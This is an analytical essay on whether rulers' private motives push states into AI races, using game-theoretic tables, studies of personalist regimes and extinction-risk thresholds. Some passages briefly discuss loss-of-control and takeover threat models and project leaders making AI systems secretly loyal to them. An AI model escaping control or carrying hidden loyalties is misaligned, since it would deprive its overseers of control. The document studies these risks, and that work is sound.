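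Rulers may also need to keep up with what their opponents can use. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. In *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, a discussion published by Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to resemble social media, which people have used both to organise and to repress. If activists had access to better foreign AI than the government's own, a ruler would have some reason to catch up, though blocking the foreign service might be cheaper.

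So the effect on a race depends on which outcomes would make the ruler safe at home. Suppose this safety is worth 7 to the ruler and everything else is as in the earlier example with logarithmic utility, where the settlement is worth 6.91, victory 7.60 and defeat 0.

| When the ruler becomes safe at home | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Only after victory | 0.47 |
| After a settlement or victory, but not after defeat | 0.95 |
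| In every case | 0.91 |
| After victory or defeat, but not under a settlement | None (the ruler races even if certain to lose) |

The ruler wants safety equally in all four rows. If anyone can buy the necessary tools, as is largely true of surveillance systems, that wish doesn't affect the race. If a settlement would guarantee the ruler those tools and defeat would take them away, the ruler becomes more cautious than the citizens.

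The last row shows the most dangerous case, a settlement that slows AI so much that rulers must keep relying on human soldiers and officials, while a race would give both sides automated ones. A ruler with a 45% chance of winning would race even if safety at home were worth only 3.5. An insecure ruler would find it easier to sign an agreement that slowed AI less, but that agreement could leave the citizens with an army that obeys one person.

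The first row would apply if only the leading state could build AI good enough to replace a ruler's supporters and could deny it to everyone else. Davidson and colleagues add that whoever seized power in the leading country might go on to control much of the world. In that case, the desires for safety at home and for dominance would give a ruler reason to do the same things.

Lasting protection from removal is worth little to a president who intends to leave when their term ends, so in a democracy this motive matters mainly for leaders who hope to stay longer than the law allows.

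### The project as a rival to the ruler

A ruler who builds very powerful AI has to put someone in charge of it. Davidson and colleagues say the people most likely to seize power include the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They warn that a project's leader could make its systems secretly loyal to that leader, and that a government with weaker AI might be unable to tell. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals.

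This danger should make a ruler more cautious about racing. The ruler in the first row of the table becomes safe at home only after victory and would gamble on a 47% chance of winning. Suppose that, after a victory, the head of the AI project might push the ruler aside and leave the ruler no better off than after a defeat. If the chance of this is 20%, the break-even probability of winning rises to 59%. If the chance is 48%, it rises to 91%, and the ruler is as cautious as the citizens.

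A modest suspicion of the engineers is therefore not enough to cancel out a strong private motive. Fear of the project favours a settlement only if the settlement would limit the project or give the ruler time to learn how to control it. If the settlement left an equally powerful project in the same hands, the ruler would face the same danger either way, and the threshold would fall back to 0.47.

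A ruler who fears the project can also try to control it without slowing down the race. Taking it over removes the private owner, but the new director may be just as dangerous, particularly if the government has merged every other project into this one. (The next section considers Xi's control of China's AI sector.) The ruler could instead keep several projects in competition, as rulers have long done with armies. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar measures to protect democracies, such as having armed forces buy AI from more than one provider. But this would divide chips and researchers between projects that a country intent on winning might prefer to combine, so coup-proofing could again reduce competence.

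There is little public evidence that any ruler has held back an AI project out of fear of its leaders. If such fears grow, they could make an agreement between rival states easier to keep. A limit on the power of any single project would protect each ruler from people at home as well as from the other state, so each would have a private reason to enforce it in their own country.

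## Does personal rule explain what China's and Russia's leaders want from AI?

A ruler with private reasons to seek AI dominance still needs other powerful people to accept the policy. This is easy under personalist rule, because one leader controls appointments and policy. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin come fairly close to that description, but Donald Trump doesn't, because he faces courts, Congress and a term limit. If personal rule were the main cause of racing for AI dominance, China and Russia should be more intent on it than the United States, but they are less so, at least in public.

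### Which autocracies start conflicts?

Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), argued that scholars of war had focused too much on the difference between democracies and autocracies and too little on differences among autocracies. She sorted autocracies by whether insiders can punish a leader for a bad decision and whether soldiers or civilians run the regime.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Insiders cannot |
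|---|---|---|
| Civilian regime | Machine | Boss |
| Military regime | Junta | Strongman |

The leader of a machine answers to party officials who are sceptical of military force, while the leader of a junta answers to officers, who tend to think that force works. Bosses and strongmen answer to nobody. They also tend to be unusually violent and ambitious, because such people are the most likely to win total power. According to Kim's (2016) summary in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, Weeks expected strongmen to start the most conflicts, closely followed by bosses, then juntas and finally machines.

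Weeks found that autocracies differ greatly in how belligerent they are, and that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. This suggests that whether a one-party state is warlike depends heavily on whether the party can restrain its leader.

Other researchers agree that autocracies differ but dispute the reason. Kim describes Lai and Slater's view that military rulers start more conflicts because, without a ruling party to keep them in power, they are insecure and use foreign disputes to win support. Debs and Goemans found that military dictators and monarchs fare worse after losing office than civilian dictators do, which makes them less willing to offer concessions.

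Kim himself notes that threats from abroad might produce both military rule and military conflict. A country with a disputed border builds a large army, which is then well placed to seize power. When he accounted for territorial rivalries, the link between military regimes and starting disputes disappeared. Military regimes were also no more aggressive than other regimes in disputes that were not about territory.

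The finding about personal rule survived this test. Kim consistently found that civilian regimes under one dominant leader were the most belligerent of all. Monarchies were the most peaceful, although some monarchs look as powerful as any boss. (One possible reason is that a king's relatives can restrain him.)

Kim's objection could still apply to AI, because a government that feels threatened may both concentrate power in one person and spend heavily on AI. Personal rule and heavy AI spending would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

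### Personalist rulers and the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI than border disputes are, because a government has to invest in them for years before it gains anything. Most earlier studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) separated personalist regimes from other autocracies and found that the personalist regimes were substantially more likely to seek them.

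Their explanation begins with regime security, meaning the safety of the ruler rather than the country. A personalist ruler with foreign enemies needs a defence, but fears coups too much to build a capable army. Saddam Hussein restricted communication between his senior officers so tightly that they could hardly plan or train. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who are less able to stage a coup. Once complete, it deters foreign governments from invading and from secretly undermining the regime, because the state's collapse could leave warheads unsecured.

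Prestige matters too, particularly to rulers who regard national achievements as their own. Other people bear the hardship that pursuing these achievements causes. North Korea funded its weapons programme during a famine, and a ruler who controls the treasury can live comfortably under sanctions and blame foreigners for them.

A 2012 draft of the article covers 1946 to 2009 and gives the estimates in detail. Way and Weeks ran every test with two sets of dates because historians disagree about when some programmes began.

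| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| The same for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after adjustments | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The third row adjusts for a country's military resources, income per person and number of land borders (a proxy for how threatened it is). It also leaves out countries whose economies are too small to attempt a bomb.

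These figures count every year of a programme, so they could be high merely because personalist regimes are bad at completing programmes. Libya's ran from 1970 to 2003 and never succeeded. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one in a given year. In their simplest version, that chance was about two and a half times as high for personalist regimes. Across all versions, the p-values ranged from 0.023 to 0.089, so some missed the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few programmes, two or three different decisions could have changed the result considerably.

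Earlier studies adjusted for each country's history of conflict, but personalist rulers start more conflicts, so this adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Way and Weeks compare it to measuring how education affects earnings while holding occupation fixed, even though education raises earnings partly by helping people get better occupations. Their result held when they added measures of rivalry and conflict anyway, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

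An ambitious AI programme would appeal to a personalist ruler for some of the same reasons as nuclear weapons, since it promises military power without powerful generals. But Way and Weeks's nuclear evidence helps explain why such rulers want enough power to be left alone, and is of little use in explaining a desire for dominance. A small arsenal is enough to deter an invasion, and Libya and North Korea had no hope of overtaking the United States.

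Nuclear weapons already protect China's and Russia's rulers from foreign attack. AI would make either ruler much safer from attack only if a rival's AI could threaten those weapons. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. If Xi or Putin came to share those fears, he would have the same motive to keep up in AI that weaker rulers had to seek the bomb.

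### How personal is Xi's or Putin's rule?

Way and Weeks measured personal rule with eight questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had put to specialists on each country. Six of those questions appear below. The answers for today's China and Russia are rough judgements based on public events, not scores from any dataset.

| Question | China under Xi | Russia under Putin |
|---|---|---|
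| Does high office depend on the leader's personal favour? | Largely | Largely |
| Does the top decision-making body merely approve what the leader wants? | Probably | Probably |
| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Largely | Yes |
| Does the leader choose most of the ruling party's top body? | Largely, since 2022 | Yes, but the party has little power |
| Has the leader disrupted the military hierarchy or created new loyal forces? | Repeated purges, but no rival army | Yes, including a National Guard created in 2016 |
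| Does the heir come from the leader's family, clan or ethnic minority? | No known heir | No known heir |

Another question, about leaders from the military who shut the officer corps out of decisions, applies to neither man. The last question is whether the leader has killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers. Outsiders will find this hard to answer, because both governments usually attribute a general's arrest to corruption.

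Both leaders have also removed limits on how long they can stay in office. China abolished its two-term limit for the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 with allies in nearly every senior post. Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could remain president until 2036.

Putin fits the description better than Xi. He rose through the security services and does not owe his position to a party that could remove him. China still has a large ruling party with its own procedures, but these may not stop one leader from dominating it. Way and Weeks counted Mao and Stalin as personalist rulers and their successors Jiang Zemin and Nikita Khrushchev as ordinary party leaders, though the formal institutions had changed much less than the leaders' power. Their January 2012 draft also used China as an example of a country whose professional bureaucracy could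 block some policies, but that was ten months before Xi became party leader.

A single regime label therefore fits China poorly. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* estimates party dominance, military rule and personalism separately and lets each change over time, so a regime can have both a dominant party and a dominant leader, as China seems to. Democracies also vary in personalism, so the United States should not automatically count as having none. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) provides an index of personalism in the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020.

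Even a leader who shares power may be hard to restrain if the people who hold it cannot work together. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, combines the two conditions in a formula for how well insiders can act against a ruler:

collective strength = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

Power-sharing and cohesion each run from 0 to 1. Cohesion is high when insiders have similar interests and low when they belong to rival factions. Insiders with a power-sharing score of 0.5 and a cohesion score of 0.8 have a strength of 0.9. If they are perfectly united but the ruler shares almost no power, with a score of 0.1, their strength is only 0.2. Kaire's example of the second case is North Korea.

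Kaire scored 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 and found that power sharing and cohesion among elites were only weakly correlated (0.23). His measure predicted repression better than two existing indices of personal rule. It also explained why Mexico's presidents grew stronger after the 1977 political reforms, although on paper more people shared power. The reforms brought in new groups who did not trust the old ones. Counting the powerful people around Xi would miss this kind of distrust, which matters because it affects whether they could agree on when to oppose him and who should replace him.

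### Could AI companies become Xi's new supporters?

In a later interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that AI might change who those people are. New sources of wealth, he says, let a ruler bring in new allies and weaken established ones. He points out that one of Xi's closest allies leads China's new Central Science and Technology Commission, which brings oversight of AI closer to Xi's inner circle. The state has also promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined technology entrepreneurs who were more independent. If the new elite owes its success to Xi, it could give him an alternative base of support and more freedom in dealing with the old elite.

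Kaire's formula shows how this could work. Suppose that China's insiders start with a power-sharing score of 0.5 and a cohesion score of 0.8, which gives them a strength of 0.9. Xi then gives some influence to AI executives and the officials who oversee them, which raises power-sharing to 0.6. But these newcomers have little in common with generals and provincial party bosses, so cohesion falls to 0.2. The insiders' strength drops to 0.72, even though Xi shares more power than before. Selectorate theory would predict the opposite, because a larger coalition should be more demanding.

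This would be a strictly private payoff, since ordinary citizens gain nothing from a change in the balance between Xi and his generals. But it comes from having a large, dependent AI industry, which doesn't have to be the best in the world. An industry that grew rich under a settlement would serve Xi just as well, provided he still decided which companies prospered. Foreign firms entering China on equal terms would threaten this arrangement more than an American lead would.

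Kaire presents the idea as a suspicion, and says nobody yet knows how far the process goes. The same facts have a simpler explanation. Any government that thought AI was important might put a trusted official in charge of it and favour companies that did what it wanted. One test would be whether the government keeps backing a loyal company that falls behind an independent one. A ruler who wanted dependable allies would do so, whereas a government that wanted the best technology would switch its support.

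### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Leaders who say that AI is vital to the nation may want several things, and only some of them require a rival to lose.

| Aim | What would satisfy it | Must a rival fall behind? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A lead large enough to dictate terms | Yes |
| Self-reliance | Technology that no foreign government can cut off | No |
| Regime security | Tools and supporters that keep the ruler in office | Not usually |
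| Diffusion | Widespread use of AI by firms and public services | No |

A settlement could in principle satisfy every aim except dominance. But to other countries, self-reliance can look like a bid for dominance. If China made all its own advanced chips, the United States would lose its main way of slowing Chinese AI, whatever the Chinese government intended.

#### Xi Jinping

China has always been open about wanting to be among the leaders in AI. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

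Xi's later statements put more weight on self-reliance and diffusion. On 25 April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, he called for self-reliance and an emphasis on practical applications. He asked for progress in basic theory, advanced chips and essential software, so that China would control every layer of its AI systems. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for ways to detect dangers early and respond to emergencies.

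The party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), which the Central Committee adopted in October 2025, have the same priorities. They call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for the use of AI throughout industry, science, public services and the management of society. The "commanding heights" they aim to seize are in AI's industrial applications, not superintelligence. A government policy of August 2025, known as AI Plus, sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

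Diffusion is a slightly surprising priority for a personalist ruler. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth using eight sets of GDP figures, eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personalism. Whenever a comparison showed autocracies growing more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes. Xi may be less typical of such rulers than the table of questions suggests, or he may think his position depends on growth. An order to adopt AI everywhere also may not produce growth, because local officials may meet the targets without making anyone more productive.

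Leaders' concern for regime security is clearest in China's AI regulations. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure it upholds "core socialist values" and does not encourage subversion. These rules slow development and make products less useful, so the government has shown that it will give up some progress for political control.

Abroad, Xi has presented China as an opponent of monopoly. His Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objects to exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop other countries developing AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. These proposals would suit a country that wanted a settlement, but they would equally suit one that was behind in AI, wanted access to foreign chips and hoped to win support in poorer countries.

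Xi's talks with Trump in 2026 are hard to interpret for similar reasons. After a summit in September, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted people involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

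Nothing made public in either meeting would stop China or the United States from racing. Xi is willing to discuss shared dangers, which requires him to give up little, but the talks don't show that he would accept inspections of Chinese data centres or a limit on what Chinese companies can build.

#### Vladimir Putin

In September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. This is the best-known statement about AI and power, and people often quote it as a declaration of intent. But in the same answer he said that a monopoly by anyone would be very undesirable, and that if Russia led the field it would share its knowledge with other countries, as it did with nuclear technology.

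The remark therefore shows how valuable Putin thought leadership in AI would be, but not that he expected Russia to achieve it. His promise to share is also less generous than it sounds. Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad and supplies their fuel, which leaves the buyers dependent on Russia for decades.

By 2025 Putin was mostly talking about sovereignty. In November, at Moscow's annual AI Journey conference, he said Russia could not allow itself to depend critically on foreign AI and needed its own language models. His economic reason was a target for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030, and his political reason was that language models influence what people believe and value. A Russian model would keep Russian users away from foreign accounts of the war in Ukraine, so for Putin self-reliance and regime security are difficult to separate.

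### Why does the most constrained leader talk most about winning?

Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins resembles Putin's 2017 remark. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were. Neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy and tight controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that American policy has also been inconsistent, since the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now allows Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions.

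If we set the three countries side by side, personal rule explains very little of what their leaders say.

| | Checks on the leader | Position in AI | Main public aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strongest | Ahead | Dominance |
| China | Weak | Close behind, with limited access to the best chips | Self-reliance and diffusion |
| Russia | Weakest | Far behind | Sovereignty |

The leader facing the strongest checks has the most ambitious aim, and the one facing the weakest has the most defensive. Capability fits this pattern much better than personal rule does, because countries talk about dominance when they have a realistic chance of it. The earlier argument that democratic leaders try hardest in contests they expect to win would also fit the American case.

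Three countries are far too few to show whether personal rule matters, and differences in capability could be hiding its effect. The earlier example with logarithmic utility shows how this could happen when victory also brings the ruler a private payoff b. The table extends that example to much worse odds, using illustrative chances.

| Chance of winning | Smallest private payoff that justifies a race |
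|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.27 |
| 0.30 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 130.6 |

If China had a 30% chance of winning, Xi would hold back even if dominance were worth as much to him personally as multiplying his wealth by a million. We could infer from his restraint only that b, his private payoff from dominance, was below 15.4, which is a weak limit. We could infer even less from Putin's restraint. A president with a 70% chance of winning might race for a much smaller private payoff, and one with a 95% chance would race even without one.

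The calculation also assumes that a reliable settlement is available, but none currently is. An American president who expects China to break any agreement may race even if he has no private motive to do so. So the comparison does not show that Trump gains more from dominance than Xi would.

#### Chips and fear

Chip controls could affect China's aims in two opposite ways. They make it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models, which is a good reason to concentrate on applying smaller ones. But they also show that the United States is willing to use technology as a weapon, which is a reason to catch up as fast as possible. Xi has emphasized both applications, which fits the first effect, and domestic chips, which fits the second.

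Looser American controls on chip exports offer a partial test of Chinese motives. If a shortage of chips has limited Chinese ambitions, a larger supply should lead Chinese companies and officials to aim for bigger models and talk more about leading the world. If fear is the main motive, a larger supply should calm them. The results will be hard to interpret because American policy keeps changing and the Chinese government may regard any relaxation as temporary.

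Fear alone does not explain the American position. Trump says the United States is ahead, yet he treats a Chinese lead as a serious danger. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that promote this belief with earlier groups who had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own ends. They also warn that the belief could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if it thinks the United States is racing.

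A personalist ruler may feel such fear more personally. Way and Weeks argue that seeing what happened to Saddam Hussein could only have made North Korea's leader want nuclear weapons more. In January 2026 an American raid removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Rulers who already distrust the United States may now see American talk of dominance as a threat to themselves as well as to their countries. Xi and Putin have less to fear than Maduro did because they have nuclear weapons, but neither can be sure how a much more advanced AI would affect that protection.

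### What do public statements reveal about private payoffs?

A ruler who wanted AI dominance for personal power would probably not say so. He would talk about sovereignty, prosperity or national security, as would a ruler who sincerely cared about those things. What leaders say also depends on their audience. Trump is speaking to voters and investors who like to hear that their country is winning. In his speeches, Xi tells thousands of officials what to work on, and he also reaches foreign governments that China hopes to reassure. Putin has to explain why Russia should pay for its own models when better foreign ones exist.

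Statements that go against a leader's interests are more informative, but these leaders have made few of them. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to denounce monopolies. If Xi kept offering to share AI after Chinese companies had taken the lead, the offer would be much stronger evidence of what he wants.

The sacrifices a government makes are better evidence of its aims than its statements. China's content rules sacrifice some model quality for political control, which suggests that regime security matters more to Xi than having the best possible models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights of many of their strongest models, which allows anyone to run a copy. A government that wanted a secret lead would probably have stopped them. But companies that are behind often give products away to weaken the leader, so these releases would be stronger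 evidence if they continued after China had caught up.

Xi would appear to have begun seeking dominance if the state forbade companies to publish their best models, merged rival laboratories into one secret project, or took chips from ordinary businesses to train a single enormous system. Each change would limit the spread of AI that he now says he wants. Even then, he might be acting out of fear of an American lead rather than for personal power.

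Weak checks at home would matter most if Chinese companies drew level with American ones. Xi could then abandon his present priorities without persuading a legislature or winning an election, and insiders who thought the change reckless would have trouble uniting to stop him. An American president who wanted to reverse course would face more obstacles, some of which would make leaving a race harder than staying in it.

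## Does a shared danger of extinction align rulers with citizens?

Rulers can usually escape the worst results of their policies. They can eat well in a famine, go into exile after a defeat and send the police to deal with unrest. But if people lost control of AI and it killed everyone, the ruler would die too. This danger could restrain even a ruler whom no court, party or parliament can.

Even a completely selfish ruler should fear extinction at least as much as an ordinary citizen does, because every private gain from dominance depends on other people being alive. A ruler can't have power without subjects, rank without rivals, or a place in history without people to read about it.

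### A race that endangers the racers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to build superintelligence. People who want the United States to build it first assume that it would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military, including those with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

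The first is war, since a rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It would hold off only if it failed to see what was at stake, if the United States somehow kept a huge project secret, or if it thought it could win the race itself. In that last case, the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

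The second danger is loss of control. An AI system that could overpower every other army could also overpower its owner's army. Gaining that much military advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country and could end its democracy. Rulers and citizens share the first two dangers, but a ruler who expects to control the system may see the third as a reason to build it.

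Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

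With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But if racing alone also brings the ruler a private gain of 7 on the same scale, the ruler holds back only when the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the private gain is above 8, the ruler races whatever the rival does. If both rulers have gains that large, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their citizens are still in a trust dilemma.

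Fear of defeat can also make a ruler more willing to risk extinction. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. Citizens who thought domination less than half as bad as extinction should prefer to hold back. Their ruler could reasonably disagree, because he or she might lose office, freedom or life under foreign domination.

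### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for two states to prefer pausing to racing. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more. The harm from the catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

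The model has four possible worlds. The thresholds in this table follow from its formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1, one of the paper's cases).

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59, if the states are level |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86, if the states are level |
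| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86, if the states are level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.35 to 3.56, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice |

A private payoff from winning can move a ruler from one world to another. Suppose the citizens of two evenly matched states think losing control would be 10 times as bad as winning would be good. By the citizens' values, the two states are in Safe Harmony. If winning is worth seven times as much to each ruler as to the citizens, and losing control is equally bad for everyone, then C is about 1.4 for the rulers instead of 10. That puts them in Preemption, where both race.

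Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. But much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, and a government can found an institute while its ruler still hopes to win.

### How much risk is growth worth?

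In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. That multiple rises as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when the multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

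| Elasticity of marginal utility | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, they should stop when the multiple reaches 5. The multiple is already 6, so they should never start, whichever elasticity is right.

Jones also considers a single risk taken at the outset. To raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, people with nearly logarithmic utility should accept a 35% chance of extinction, while those with an elasticity of 2 should accept 4.9%. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the second group should accept only 7.1%, because their utility has an upper limit. (Longer lives would raise these figures a great deal, for the reasons given in the discussion of ageing rulers.)

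Rich people should be less willing to take such gambles, and most rulers are rich. By Jones's formula, an average American should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes 1,000 times as much should accept only 0.8% with logarithmic utility, and about 0.001% with an elasticity of 2. If rulers wanted only more consumption from AI, they would be far more careful than their citizens.

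### The citizens' limit and the ruler's

Jones compares a future with advanced AI to one without it. If a settlement offers another way to get rich, people should accept much less risk than that comparison suggests.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any of these works. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a settlement is worth 6.91 to citizens and victory 7.60. Adding 10 for being alive at today's level of wealth instead of dead raises these values to 16.91 and 17.60. Suppose that the settlement carries no risk of extinction and that the country is certain to win the race if everyone survives. If r is the risk of extinction from the race, the race is worth (1 − r) × 17.60 to citizens, which is more than 16.91 only if r is below 4%.

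For a ruler with a private payoff of 7 from winning, victory is worth 24.60. This ruler accepts a risk of up to 31%.

If no settlement were available and the only alternative were keeping today's wealth, citizens would accept an extinction risk of up to 43%. A guaranteed share lowers that limit by a factor of about eleven, but it lowers the ruler's limit only from 59% to 31%.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk, which is between the two limits, so the citizens would refuse it and the ruler would accept it. A private payoff of 2.3, equivalent to a tenfold increase in wealth, would be enough to justify that risk to the ruler.

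These limits depend heavily on the value of being alive. Jones's estimate for Americans corresponds to 6 on this scale.

| Value of being alive at today's wealth | Citizens' limit | Limit of a ruler with a private payoff of 1 | Limit of a ruler with a private payoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.1% | 12% | 37% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 31% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

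Everyone becomes more cautious as the value of being alive rises, but a ruler with a private payoff of 7 still accepts at least seven times as much risk as the citizens do. If the settlement also carries some risk, everyone would accept more risk in a race. With a 5% chance of extinction under the settlement, the citizens would accept a chance of about 9% in a race and this ruler 35%.

Assuming that victory is certain makes the ruler look more reckless than the ruler would look in most real contests. The next table again sets the value of being alive at 10 and shows how likely victory must be, if everyone survives, for each to race.

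| Risk of extinction from racing | Citizens' break-even probability | Break-even probability of a ruler with a private payoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10% | None | 0.60 |
| 20% | None | 0.76 |
| 30% | None | 0.97 |

In an even contest, a risk of just over 2% is enough to stop this ruler. A shared danger can therefore restrain even a very ambitious ruler whose country is evenly matched with its rival, but it has much less effect on a ruler who is confident of winning.

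### Disasters that a ruler could survive

Many of the disasters people fear from AI would leave survivors, and rulers would probably be among them because they have guards, doctors, stores of food and often a bunker. Suppose a race carries a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill half of all citizens but have only a 5% chance of killing the ruler. A citizen's risk of death is then 5%, which is above the 4% limit, while the ruler's is 0.5%, so even a ruler with no private payoff from dominance would race.

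An AI takeover that left people alive could instead divide rulers from citizens. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up at the top of the international order. Many citizens' daily lives might change little, but the ruler would lose power, so a ruler who wants power has a private reason to fear that outcome.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that the warning from a smaller disaster will not frighten everyone into stopping, because the reward for coming first will be as large as before. Its remedies include private liability, which makes whoever deploys an unsafe system bear a loss that their rivals do not. For a ruler, the nearest equivalent is losing office or going to prison after a disaster, so accountability at home matters most for disasters the ruler would survive.

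### Rulers who do not believe in the danger

The danger of extinction can restrain a ruler only if the ruler thinks extinction might happen. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work. Real rulers can find experts on either side of the question, and the rulers with the most to gain from winning have the strongest motive to listen to the optimists.

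Rulers may dismiss warnings because of who gives them, as President Trump seemed to do when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

Officials may also understate the danger to the ruler. Suppose that engineers put the risk of extinction at 20%, and that each of three layers of officials halves the figure to please a superior. The ruler hears 2.5%, which is within even the citizens' limit, and might approve the race. This is a familiar problem for autocrats. In March 2022, American officials said that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going. A ruler who suspects that officials are understating the risk can ignore their reassurance, but still won't know the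 true figure.

The least worried ruler can put everyone else in danger. If three rulers could each start a race, and each has an independent 20% chance of dismissing the risk, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them dismisses it.

### A rival who races anyway

A ruler who fully believes in the danger may still race if holding back would not reduce it. Suppose a rival is certain to race and joining in adds no risk. If everyone survives, citizens whose country stays out keep today's wealth, worth 10, while those whose country joins in and wins get 17.60. The risk of extinction reduces both values by the same proportion, so joining is better at any risk short of certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect. The ruler and the citizens no longer disagree, but only because both now want to race.

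Joining the race may be attractive even if it adds a lot of risk. Suppose a rival racing alone creates a 10% risk of extinction and a second racer raises it to 30%. For citizens with an even chance of winning, joining is worth 0.7 × 13.80, or 9.66, while staying out is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The same citizens would refuse a 4% risk if they could have a settlement.

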